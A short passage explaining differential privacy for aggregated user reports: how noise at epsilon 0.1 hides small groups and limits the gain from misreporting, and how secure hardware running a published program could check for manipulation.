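Strong privacy also makes small groups harder to detect. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise in a single count is about 14 yeses, which would hide a group of ten people with an unusual taste.

Differential privacy discourages lying. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a user who changes her clicks can raise the probability of any result by at most a factor of 1.11, for example from 40% to 44%, so she has little to gain from exaggerating. A large group of coordinated accounts could still have a considerable effect.

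Secure server hardware, which Google now uses to train its keyboard models, could make it easier to check for manipulation while protecting privacy. A published program could calculate medians, apply caps and test for abnormal reports inside the hardware, then release only a protected result. Users would have to trust the hardware and the program, and the program would still need a rule for telling manipulators from users with rare tastes.
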